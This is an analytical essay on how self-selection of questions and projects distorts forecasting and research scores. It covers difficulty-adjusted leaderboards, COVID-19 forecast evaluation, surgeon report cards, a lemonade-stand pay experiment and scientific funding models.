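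The leaderboard now converts the average adjusted score into an index, 100 × (1 − √average), and counts a negative average as zero. Clara's index would be 61 and David's 68. An average of 0.25, the Brier score for always saying 50%, gives an index of 50.

The adjusted Brier score is still proper, unlike the item response estimate. The adjustment is the same whatever probability a system states, so it doesn't change which probability has the best expected score.

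The leading models answer every question they are given, so difficulty adjustment matters most when comparing models from different rounds. A new round starts every two weeks, and a model released in the fall can't be fairly tested on questions whose answers came out in the spring.

 

Comparing scores across rounds requires at least one forecaster that took part in both. Suppose models in the spring round average 0.18 and an entirely new set in the fall round averages 0.14, where lower is better. The new models may be better, or their questions may have been easier, and the averages alone don't show which. If an unchanged older model answered both rounds and scored 0.20 each time, the questions were probably about equally hard and the new models are better.

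### Pairwise comparison of COVID-19 forecasts

During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals. Teams joined at different times and covered different places. The organizers scored the teams' forecast ranges with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. Scores tend to be lower when there are few cases or deaths, so a team that took part only in quiet periods would have had a misleadingly good average.

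Suppose one team's average score, where lower is better, is 10 over ten quiet weeks and 90 over ten weeks of a surge, or 50 overall. A second team forecasts only in the quiet weeks and averages 12. Its scores are 20% worse than the first team's in the weeks both teams forecast, but its overall average looks about four times as good.

Pairwise comparison uses only the shared forecasts. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of combined COVID-19 forecasts, describes the steps. For each pair of forecasters, the analyst divides one's average score on the shared dates by the other's, which gives 1.2 for the second team in the example. The analyst then takes the geometric mean of each forecaster's ratios against all the others, so that being twice as good as one opponent and half as good as another cancels out. Finally, the analyst divides each forecaster's result by that of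 a reference forecaster, whose own score becomes 1.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models that each made between 9,660 and 15,460 forecasts over 79 weeks. They measured the models against a simple baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's. A combination of all the eligible models had 39% less error than the baseline after adjustment for difficulty (a score of 0.61). *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* uses the same kind of comparison for flu.

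The adjustment was necessary because some forecasts were much harder than others. The baseline's average score was 35.8 for forecasts one week ahead and 70.1 for forecasts four weeks ahead, so a team could have roughly halved its raw score by making only one-week forecasts.

A team's choice of forecasts could still affect its relative score. One week ahead, 11 models beat the baseline, while 19 beat it four weeks ahead, and different models did best in different phases of the pandemic. Cramer and colleagues left out models that had covered too few places or weeks, and the rankings changed little when they varied the cut-offs. They acknowledge that requiring this coverage may have excluded valuable methods that teams had applied only narrowly.

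### What the adjustments assume about skipped questions

All these methods assume that, after allowing for a forecaster's ability and a question's difficulty, her decision to skip the question is unrelated to how well she would have done on it. Statisticians call a version of this assumption "missing at random". In the simple additive model, a forecaster can still skip every hard question without biasing the comparison, as long as her lead over other people would have been the same on those questions as on the ones she answered.

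Adjusting scores for question difficulty can still mislead if a forecaster skips questions on which she would do worse than usual relative to others. Suppose Elena beats other forecasters by 0.05 on economics and does worse than them by 0.05 on sports. If she answers equal numbers of both, her adjusted score is average. If she answers only economics questions, she looks better than average by 0.05, even if the difficulty estimates are correct, because her record includes no sports forecasts. Pairwise comparison, which scores two forecasters on the questions both answered, has the same problem because Elena shares only economics questions with others.

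Selection can also make good forecasters look worse. Suppose only specialists answer a question about a local election and their scores average 0.10, although forecasters in general would have averaged 0.25. The question looks easy, so a specialist who scores 0.10 gets no credit for knowing more than most people. A model can correct this if the specialists also do well on other questions, but not if this election is the only subject they know.

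Merkle and colleagues' model assumes that forecasters' ability is unrelated to which questions they answer. They warn that good forecasters could also break this assumption by choosing easy questions. The model can then attribute some of their skill to the easiness of the questions.

They avoided most of these problems by analyzing only 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions. They thought the full data set, with 1,593 people and 199 questions, was unlikely to satisfy the assumption. Their results therefore show how well the model works when people skip very few questions, which is when a platform needs it least.

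### Records with too little overlap

The methods also need enough shared questions to connect everyone's records. In the first example, Sam linked Ruth and Tom by answering both questions. If he had answered only X, no one could tell whether Tom was a worse forecaster than Ruth or had a harder question. The same problem would arise for two alignment researchers who predicted only the results of their own experiments.

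Sharing only a few questions is not much better than sharing none. Suppose the difference between two people's Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. With five shared questions, the standard error of their average difference is 0.09, which is too large to reliably detect a true difference of 0.05. With 100 shared questions, the standard error falls to 0.02.

Merkle and colleagues suggest giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone else has already answered. A group of committed forecasters who answer everything could also link people who answered different questions. Either method makes scores comparable, but neither shows how Elena would do on the sports questions she skips.

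### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Himmelstein and colleagues tested adjusted scores on people who chose their own questions. In a 2018 tournament, 326 volunteers could answer as many of 188 questions as they liked. They answered 14 on average, but the number varied widely. The researchers split the questions into the 94 that resolved first and the 94 that resolved later, and estimated each person's ability from each half separately.

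The correlation between the two halves was 0.36 for accuracy standardized within each question, 0.40 for a model that also allowed for the timing of forecasts, and 0.36 for an item response model. A correlation of 0.40 means the estimate from the first half accounts for 16% of the variation in the estimate from the second. Track records were therefore informative, but many people who did well in the first half did not do well in the second.

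These correlations are much lower than the 0.73 that Merkle and colleagues found. The studies differed in several ways, so free choice may not be the reason. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that earlier tests of item response models used only questions that an unusually large number of people had answered, which may limit how widely the results apply.

Before the tournament, the volunteers also took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The results, together with age, gender and education, accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. They were most useful when people had little forecasting history. As more questions resolved, past accuracy became the better predictor.

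Question selection can affect a forecaster's score even when the score is consistent between the two halves. If Elena answers only economics questions all year, she will beat other people by about 0.05 in both halves. Anyone who uses her record to predict that she will keep doing well on economics will be right, but the record would mislead anyone who wanted her opinion on a game.

### Choosing as a skill

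A forecaster's choice of questions may also be evidence of skill, since someone who recognizes which questions she can answer well knows something about the limits of her knowledge. Atanasov and Himmelstein include question selection among the signs of a good forecaster, and cite work by Bennett and Steyvers on how often people skip impossible questions, which have no correct answer. An organizer can measure this skipping rate without waiting for any events to happen.

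In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) added people's choices of which questions to answer to their item response model. They found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and concluded that selection data improved estimates of ability beyond the forecasts alone. In their earlier paper, they had proposed giving each person a second trait, a tendency to respond, that would influence both which questions she answers and what she forecasts.

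Answering more questions is different from choosing the right ones. Good forecasters may answer more because they are more interested, have more time or enjoy getting good scores. The link between skill and the number of questions answered could also weaken if a platform used it in a ranking. Merkle and colleagues see a possible benefit in encouraging participation, but people who knew that answering more questions made them look skilled could answer hundreds carelessly, as they could under Metaculus's old points system.

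Letting people choose which questions to answer may also improve the crowd's forecast, depending on the mistakes that those who skip a question would have made. Suppose 100 people could answer a question, and ten of them know the subject. The ten are typically off by 10 points and the other 90 by 30 points, with independent errors. The average of all 100 forecasts is typically off by about 3 points, and so is the average of the ten specialists, because independent errors largely cancel out. But if the other 90 also share a misconception that makes their forecasts 10 points too high, the average of all 100 will typically be off by about 9 points, so the crowd does much better if those 90 skip the question.

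This gives some support to Tetlock's advice to work on questions where effort is likely to help. Sempere and Lawsen's objection, that clients need answers to the questions they actually have, applies when a client assigns the question. A forecaster's record on questions she chose is a reasonable guide to how well she will do on a question she volunteers for, but it may overstate how well she will do if a client picks her from a leaderboard and assigns her the question.

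To measure how much better forecasters do on questions they choose, a platform could assign each forecaster some questions at random and let her choose others. Suppose her score is better than other people's by 0.05 on 200 questions she chose and by 0.01 on 200 she was assigned. A client who brings his own question should expect an advantage closer to 0.01. The gap of 0.04 could come from knowing her strengths or from working harder on subjects she likes, and an adjustment based only on the questions she chose would miss it.

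## When the forecaster also chooses the project

Forecasters on a public platform choose among questions about events they mostly can't influence. A researcher whose employer scores her predictions has more freedom because she also chooses the project, and each project creates its own question about whether it will produce a stated result.

### Three projects

Suppose a researcher can take one of three projects this year. The first extends a method she has used many times and has a 95% chance of producing the result she predicted. The second tries something new and has a 25% chance. The third has a 5% chance. She knows these chances and states them honestly, so her expected Brier score on a project with chance q is q(1 − q).

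| Chance of success | Score if it succeeds | Score if it fails | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

The safe project and the long shot have the same expected score, because a likely failure is as easy to predict as a likely success. The 25% project has an expected score about four times as bad. A researcher who cared only about her score would avoid projects with uncertain results but would have no reason to avoid long shots.

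The long shot scores this well only if she is willing to write 5% in a record that her funders may read. If she writes 50% to make the project look worth paying for, her expected score worsens to 0.25. If she is overconfident and sincerely writes 70%, it worsens to 0.47. Long shots therefore help a forecaster's score if she recognizes them and reports their low odds, but hurt it if she has to oversell them.

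### Credit for success

No employer could reward researchers only for their prediction scores, because a researcher who does no work knows her project will fail and can get a perfect score by predicting 0%. Employers and funders therefore also have to reward successful results, which breaks the tie between the safe project and the long shot.

The table shows two ways of giving credit, measured in the same units as the Brier score. In the first, every success earns 0.2. In the second, a success earns 0.2 on the safe project, 0.8 on the 25% project and 4 on the long shot. The researcher's payoff is her expected credit minus her expected Brier score.

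| Chance of success | Payoff if every success earns the same | Payoff if harder successes earn more |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25% | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5% | −0.04 | 0.15 |

If every success earns the same credit, the safe project is easily the best choice. If harder successes earn more, the expected credit is about 0.2 for all three projects, so their ranking depends on the prediction score. The long shot then does slightly better than the safe project. The 25% project comes last in both cases.

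A preference for safe work therefore needs a second cause, such as funders who dislike failure or don't pay enough extra for breakthroughs. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates communities of conservative and risk-taking labs. Risk-taking was more likely to take over when risky successes earned more credit. According to the paper, labs that attempt risky projects will have fewer successes to show if those projects are hard to fund and publish.

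Funders may well be cautious in this way. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. A researcher who expects this has a reason to choose the 95% project even if nobody scores her predictions. Scoring them would make the 25% project less attractive than both the safe project and the long shot, but it would not make the long shot any less attractive compared with the safe project.

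### Why uncertain results teach more

The log score shows more clearly what a researcher gives up by avoiding uncertain results. With its sign reversed and logarithms to base 2, it becomes a penalty measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in one toss of a fair coin. If she states the true probability q, her expected penalty is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is also the formula for entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain someone is about an outcome. On the 95% project, her penalty is 0.07 bits for a success and 4.32 for a failure, which average 0.29 bits when weighted by their chances. On the 25% project, the penalties are 2 bits and 0.42, and the weighted average is 0.81 bits. The long shot has the same entropy as the safe project, 0.29 bits.

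Her uncertainty about the result is H(q) before the experiment and zero once she knows the result, so H(q) is both the information she expects to gain and her expected penalty. If she chooses projects to keep the penalty low, she chooses the ones she expects to learn least from. She would need about three safe projects to learn as much, in bits, as from one project with a 25% chance.

The safe project and the long shot also tie only if the forecaster is asked just whether her project will succeed. Suppose the long shot could fail in four equally likely ways, and her employer asks her to predict which of the five possible outcomes will occur. Her expected penalty is 0.29 bits for whether it succeeds plus 1.9 bits for how it fails (2 bits in the 95% of cases where it does), or 2.19 bits in total. If the safe project can fail in only one way, its penalty stays at 0.29 bits. Asking for detailed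 predictions would therefore discourage open-ended projects much more than asking for yes-or-no predictions does.

However, the amount of information a result provides doesn't determine how useful it is. Learning whether the last digit of a measurement is odd or even provides a full bit, but nobody needs to know. A final check on a drug with a 95% chance of passing provides only 0.29 bits on average, but it could save lives if the drug fails.

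A long shot can also be worth more than a project with a less certain result. Suppose each takes two months. The long shot has a 5% chance of saving other researchers 100 months of work, so its expected gain is five months. The other project has a 25% chance of saving them four months, so its expected gain is one month. A researcher who chooses the long shot to protect her score also makes the better choice. The harm from avoiding uncertain results depends on how often the most valuable projects are also the uncertain ones, which nobody can work out from the scores.

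### Weak wording

A researcher can also improve her score by predicting something less demanding about the same project. Suppose she expects a new method to raise a test result by about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The prediction that the result will rise by at least 5 points has a 50% chance of coming true and an expected score of 0.25. The prediction that it will rise at all has an 89% chance and an expected score of 0.09.

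She can do better still by predicting that at least one of twelve measures will improve. Even if the method is useless and each measure has only a 20% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one does is 93%, for an expected score of 0.06. She could also predict failure just as safely, for example by saying that the method won't double the result.

A researcher who words her forecasts weakly is under less pressure to choose safe projects, since she can take on uncertain work and still have an excellent record. But that record is then a poor measure of her foresight. Two researchers with identical projects and knowledge could score very differently because one made bolder claims.

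### Predicting late

She could instead wait for a pilot study before writing down her prediction. Suppose the project with a 25% chance of success has a pilot that gives the right result nine times out of ten. The pilot will look promising 30% of the time, and the project's chance of success is then 75%. Otherwise, the chance drops to about 4%. Waiting for the pilot lowers her expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.08.

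Her expected log penalty falls from 0.81 bits to 0.40 because the pilot gave her 0.41 bits of information before she made her prediction. Running a pilot is good research practice and she may not be trying to cheat, but readers will overrate her foresight if they think she made the prediction before collecting any data.

If she can predict late, she also has reason to choose projects with cheap, informative pilots over those that reveal nothing until the end. Even if two projects each start with a 25% chance of success, she can expect a much better score on the one whose progress she can see early.

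### Dropping projects

Failures can also disappear from the record if a researcher abandons projects before anyone scores her forecasts. Suppose she starts twelve projects that each have a 25% chance of success, and forecasts a 90% chance for each. If three succeed and nine fail, her average Brier score is 0.61. If she drops the nine as soon as they start going badly, and nobody scores those forecasts, her average is 0.01.

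An honest researcher would damage her score by doing the same. If she said 25% each time, her failures would score 0.0625 and her successes 0.5625. Dropping the failures would raise her average from 0.1875 to 0.5625, which is three times as bad. She would also look underconfident, because every project left on her record had succeeded. She could fix both problems by predicting success with high confidence from the start.

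Dropped projects are hard to spot from outside. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) observe in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that scientists' CVs list their publications, not the hours they worked or the risky projects that came to nothing. Unless researchers have to register every prediction when a project begins, they can take on uncertain work at little risk to their records, as long as failing projects become obvious early enough to abandon.

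### Standard projects and accurate benchmarks

Economists have several models of why people choose cautious projects. Most concern people judged by their results, so they apply only partly to prediction scores.

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, considers managers who care about their reputations and whose ability the market can't observe directly. Each manager's results depend partly on luck that other managers share, so the market judges managers by comparing them. The comparison is more accurate for managers who follow the industry standard than for those who innovate. Zwiebel also assumes that pay changes abruptly when performance is low.

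Under these assumptions, most managers may turn down an innovation even if it is better than the standard in the strong sense that it is at least as likely to reach any level of performance. Managers of very high or very low ability are more likely to accept it.

A simple example shows why average managers are the most cautious. Suppose a firm fires anyone whose measured performance is below zero. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for managers who follow the standard and 2 for those who choose the innovation, which also raises true performance by 0.5. A manager with an ability of 1 has a 98% chance of keeping her job with the standard and 77% with the innovation, so she chooses the standard. A manager with an ability of −1 has a 2% chance with the standard and 40% with the innovation, so he chooses the innovation. A manager with an ability of 6 is almost certain to keep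 her job either way, so she can choose the innovation because it is the better project.

Zwiebel's model doesn't fit an average Brier score, because that score doesn't depend on how other forecasters do. It fits a relative score better, especially if researchers lose funding when their score falls below a fixed level. Many colleagues can make a sensible forecast about a standard experiment, but few can do so for an unusual one, so the benchmark for an unusual project is less reliable.

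However, a relative score also rewards predictions on questions that other people get wrong, which may favor the unusual project. If she knows it has a 25% chance of success and her colleagues say 50%, she beats them by 0.0625 on average. But one time in four the project succeeds, and she does worse by 0.31. A researcher with a secure job should accept that risk, but one close to losing her funding may not.

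Career worries may also make people cautious about the forecasts themselves. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones. This fits the idea that people take fewer risks when they have more to lose, although the analysts were choosing forecasts, not projects.

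### When observers know the risk

When a researcher states a probability, other people learn how risky the project was, and this can change which project is best for the researcher's reputation. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, review models in which a manager dislikes risk and the market estimates his ability from his project's result, which is the sum of his ability, the project's quality and luck.

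Suppose ability has a variance of 1 across managers, and a manager can choose a project in which luck has a variance of either 1 or 4. If the market knows which project he chose, it gives less weight to the result of the noisier one. The variance of its new estimate of his ability is then 0.5 after the quieter project and 0.2 after the noisier one, so a manager who wants to protect his reputation chooses the noisier one. If the market can't see his choice and assumes he took the quieter project, the variance is still 0.5 after the quieter project but 1.25 after the noisier one, so he chooses the quieter one.

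A researcher who publicly predicts a 25% chance of success is closer to the first case. Readers know that the project will probably fail, so they have little reason to think less of her if it does. Recording predictions could therefore make risky projects safer for her reputation. But her average Brier score isn't adjusted for how risky her projects are, because the score from a 25% project counts as much as the score from a 95% project.

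The same chapter covers a manager who can plausibly say that no project was available. In the basic model he then does nothing, because any project could lower the market's opinion of him. A researcher has a similar option if predictions are voluntary, since she can keep working on whatever she likes without predicting anything.

Who can see the record may also matter. *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) models managers whose performance only their current employer can see. They get small raises after unexpectedly good performance and large pay cuts after unexpectedly bad performance, so even those who don't mind risk avoid it. The model could apply to a lab that keeps its researchers' scores secret, but not to a published track record.

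### Paying for exploration

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how an employer should pay a worker to try a new method that will probably do worse at first. In each of the model's two periods, the worker can use a standard method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or shirk. The employer sees only successes and failures. Neither the employer nor the worker minds risk, pay can't be negative, and the employer can commit in advance to the pay for both periods.

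Suppose the standard method works 70% of the time, while a new method has a 60% chance of always working and a 40% chance of never working. A worker who uses the standard method twice can expect 1.4 successes. If she tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the standard one, she can expect 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.48. The employer would therefore like her to try the new method first, although her first attempt is then more likely to fail than if she used the standard one.

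Ordinary performance pay would discourage her from exploring, because the standard method is more likely to succeed early. The cheapest contract that gets her to explore pays nothing for an early success alone. It pays for success in the second period, whether or not the first attempt succeeded, and sometimes also for an early failure.

Paying for an early failure makes sense when failure is the best evidence that she tried the new method. In the example, her chance of failing early is 40% with the new method and 30% with the standard one, a ratio of 1.33. Her chance of two successes is 60% with the new method and 49% with the standard one, a ratio of 1.22. An early failure is therefore the stronger evidence, and the employer should pay for it if the new method takes enough extra effort. He also has to pay more for two successes, because otherwise she could do no work and collect the payment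 for failing.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports laboratory evidence that tolerating early failure while rewarding later success encourages exploration.

Manso's model doesn't fit prediction scores directly, because the Brier score doesn't reward success, but his point about judging people over a longer period still applies. If the worker uses the standard method and predicts 70% each time, her expected score is 0.21 per project. If she starts with the new method and predicts 60%, she expects 0.24 on the first project, which is slightly worse. By the second project, she knows whether the new method works. If it does, she can predict 100% and score 0. If not, she goes back to the standard method and expects 0.21. Her expected score on the second project is therefore 0.084, and her average over both is 0.162.

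She would have a reason to try the new method if her employer looked at both projects, but a reason to avoid it if the employer looked only at the first. The advantage of trying it would shrink or disappear if she could learn little about the second project from the result of the first.

Frequent evaluation can do harm in business as well. Manso cites a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project to avoid missing that quarter's consensus earnings forecast. In Manso's model, an employer who can offer pay for only one period at a time sometimes can't get the worker to explore at all.

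### Effort that nobody can see

Gross and Bergstrom apply similar reasoning to science. In their model, all scientists are alike, and each carries out one study, choosing how much risk to take and how hard to work. Riskier studies are more likely to produce nothing publishable but are more valuable when they succeed. The scientific community can't observe risk or effort, so it can reward only results. Scientists mind the risk only because it threatens their livelihoods.

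When a study fails, others may not be able to tell whether the scientist took a risk or didn't work hard. To encourage effort, the community has to give larger rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't, but this also penalizes those whose risky studies failed. It could make up for that with very large rewards for major discoveries, but then scientists' livelihoods would depend too much on luck. Because the community consists of scientists, it settles for more even rewards and safer research.

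In one of their examples, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), where e is effort and r is risk, both between 0 and 1. The average value of a publishable result is r, so expected output is e × r × (1 − r). Output is highest, at 0.25, when scientists work as hard as they can and take a risk of one half. Under the rewards that scientists prefer, output is about 0.203, 19% lower.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that scientists take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. When effort also affects the value of what gets published, they show the same result in a numerical example but don't prove it in general. If the scientific community could see effort, it could give the same reward to everyone who worked hard, whatever they found, and the problem would disappear even if risk stayed hidden.

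Their model describes the rewards attached to a prediction score better than it describes the score itself. An employer can learn something from a stated probability about the risk a researcher took, but nothing reliable about how hard she worked. In their example, a scientist who takes a risk of 0.75 has a 25% chance of publishing if she works as hard as she can and a 12.5% chance if she makes half the effort. Either way, she can state her chance honestly, and her predictions will be well calibrated over many projects. But her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.19 if she works hard and 0.11 if she doesn't. To keep her working hard, her employer has to pay enough for success to outweigh the better score she would get by slacking. Unless he pays more for harder successes, that payment also makes the safe project more attractive.

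## What happened where people were scored on cases they chose

No study seems to have directly tested whether scoring researchers' predictions changes which projects they choose. The closest evidence comes from heart surgeons whose patients' death rates became public, volunteers who ran a simulated lemonade stand, biologists with different kinds of funding, and psychologists whose papers journals accepted before seeing the results.

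Three things could change people's behavior in these settings: being measured, having money or reputation depend on the measure, and being free to choose their own cases. No study varied all three.

| Setting | Measure | What depended on it | What people could choose | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Patients' deaths | Reputation and referrals | Which patients to operate on | States with and without public death rates |
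| Lemonade stand | Profit | Pay, in some groups | Location and recipe | Ways of paying |
| Life sciences | Published work | Renewal of funding | Research projects | Funders with different rules |
| Psychology papers | Whether the hypothesis held up | Publication, in the standard format | Research question | Journals deciding before or after the results |

### Surgeons and sicker patients

In a bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery in the heart. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for the operation in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were. People called the published tables report cards.

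The adjustment could use only what was in the data, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more. Suppose a report card is calculated using a 4% risk of death for every patient with diabetes, but a surgeon can tell that half of them have a 2% risk and the other half 6%. If he operates on 200 of the lower-risk patients, he can expect four deaths instead of the predicted eight, so he will look twice as good as an average surgeon without being more skilled.

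*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment were right on average. One reason is that luck affects death rates more when patients are sicker. A surgeon who operates on 100 patients with a 2% risk of death will usually have a death rate within 1.4 percentage points of the expected one. If the risk is 10%, the rate will usually be within 3 points. The surgeon with sicker patients is therefore more likely to land at either end of the rankings by chance, and he may fear a ruined reputation more than he values an undeserved good one. Weak surgeons also have reason to prefer healthy patients because almost every surgeon gets good results with them, which makes differences in skill harder to see.

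In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Studies of New York's report cards found large improvements in care, including fewer deaths after bypass surgery. But the meaning of those figures was disputed, because the studies covered only people who had the operation. The death rate could have fallen because surgeons turned the sickest patients away.

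To test this, Dranove and colleagues used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. They measured how sick patients were by how much had been spent on their hospital care in the year before admission. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, both for bypass patients and for heart attack patients. Surgeons can often decline bypass patients because most of these operations are planned, but hospitals have little choice about admitting heart attack patients because they are emergencies.

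Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' earlier hospital spending fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed in the other states. For heart attack patients, it rose by about 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. In the full analysis, the report cards accounted for a drop of roughly 4% to 5% in how sick bypass patients were, and no drop for heart attack patients. Since the same report cards were in force for both groups, the contrast is good evidence that freedom to choose cases matters.

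The choice of patients also changed the apparent effect of the report cards on death rates. Among people who had bypass surgery, the report cards appeared to reduce the death rate within a year by about one percentage point, much as the New York studies had found. Among all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, the death rate rose by an estimated 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, though this increase could be due to chance.

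The harm was clearer for sicker patients, those who had been in the hospital during the year before their heart attack. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more than healthier patients' did, and their rate of readmission for another heart attack rose about 0.5 points more. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure.

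Avoiding bypass surgery on the sick can't account for all of this. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, although the report cards didn't cover that procedure. Their angioplasty rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points from a base of 8.8%. Treatment also slowed, with fewer heart attack patients having either procedure within a day of admission. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment for very sick people.

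The report cards also had a benefit, because sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, the study's rough proxy for better hospitals. Bypass patients' earlier spending fell by about a sixth at other hospitals, relative to the rest of the country, but stayed about the same at teaching hospitals. Public scores may therefore help people with difficult cases find someone able to handle them, even while encouraging others to refuse those cases.

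Only two states had these report cards, so some other change in their heart care could have affected the results. When the researchers used just three neighboring states for comparison, the shift towards healthier bypass patients and the harm to sicker ones remained, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. The data cover at most the first four years. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might improve or stop doing the operation, which could outweigh the early harm.

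Dranove and colleagues propose judging hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness, so that refusing to operate on a patient doesn't remove him from the record. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and they found no robust sign that surgeons there moved towards healthier patients. This only weakly supports the proposal, because those states used cruder data and doctors may have ignored the results.

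Who sees the scores may also matter. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post, cites the 2003 study and a 2012 paper by Chen and Meinecke. It concludes that report cards affect the selection of patients, and improve quality, only when they are public. If so, keeping scores private would avoid making surgeons choosier but would also give up the improvement in quality. According to the post, surgeons' choice of patients is hard to separate from patients' choice of surgeons because both happen at once.

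Surgeons with report cards are in much the same position as forecasters who can skip questions. They are less like researchers scored on their predictions, because surgeons need good results to lower their death rates, while researchers can get good Brier scores from bad results that are easy to predict.

### Paying for profits at a lemonade stand

A laboratory experiment can change how people are paid while keeping the measure and the choices the same. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso had volunteers run a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, the volunteers chose a location, price, color, and the amounts of lemon and sugar, then saw their profit.

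The volunteers started with a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district but had never tried another location. The best location was the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade. A volunteer who moved there had to change at least two other things to match the old profit, so exploring was likely to cost money at first.

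The table shows how often people tried other locations in the first ten rounds and how many ended the game at the school. Between 46 and 78 people played under each scheme.

| Pay | Early rounds spent away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profit from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profit from the last ten rounds only | 82% | 80% |
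| Last ten rounds only, but the game ends early if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of paying people according to a measure. Both groups saw their profits and could sell wherever they liked, but only one group's pay depended on those profits. Fewer people in that group were selling at the school at the end, although a difference of this size could arise by chance about 9% of the time. The difference in early exploration is even less certain.

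The evidence about timing is much stronger. People who kept half of their later profits were twice as likely to reach the school as people who kept half of all their profits, and a difference that large would arise by luck about 1 time in 10,000. They also made more money for the business, averaging 111 units of the game's currency per round, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for those who kept half of all profits.

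People on a fixed wage faced no penalty for failing, but they also had no reward for thinking. They spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 30 or 31 in the other two groups. They also kept poorer records of what they had tried, which made their exploration less systematic.

The threat of ending the game early undid most of the benefit of delayed pay. Volunteers could avoid an early end by sticking with the old manager's recipe, and many did. Compensation for an early end brought back some of the exploration. The figures for the final location leave out people whose game ended early, but the shares for the first ten rounds include everyone. A minimum score for keeping research funding could have a similar effect if researchers could reach it with safe work.

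Attitudes to risk also seem to matter. Among people paid on every round, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to end at the school. The experimenters could randomly assign pay schemes but not attitudes to risk, so another trait may explain this difference.

The sessions lasted about an hour and people earned $24 on average, so the conditions were very different from those of a research career. The designers had also made sure there was a better location than the business district. If the business district had been the best location, the people who stayed there would have been right. A team that includes a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is repeating the experiment with the three main pay schemes. AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* lists the study as ongoing, with dates from March 2025 to April 2026.

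The game would be closer to the question about researchers if the experimenters asked volunteers to predict each round's profit and paid some of them for accuracy instead of profit. Someone paid for accuracy could sell the same lemonade in the same place 20 times and predict the same profit every time.

### Biologists with more time to fail

Scientists also face a trade-off between safe and risky work. In 1980, the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007, he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

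In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story before asking whether a more patient funder gets more work of this kind. A typical NIH grant pays for a specific project over three to five years. Reviewers want to see preliminary results and are reluctant to renew a grant if the project fails.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization, chooses scientists instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years and renews them at least once, and they can change direction whenever an idea isn't working. A scientist whose appointment ends gets two more years of funding to find other support.

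The institute seems more lenient early on. About 15% of its investigators lost their appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. How much good work they had published in the previous term predicted whether they kept their appointments at the second review, but not at the first. This is close to the pay scheme that worked best at the lemonade stand, and to what Manso's model recommends.

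The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields but still relied mainly on NIH funding. After dropping people with no reasonable match in the other group, Azoulay and colleagues had 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of Hughes investigators, and looked at how each group's output changed after the appointments.

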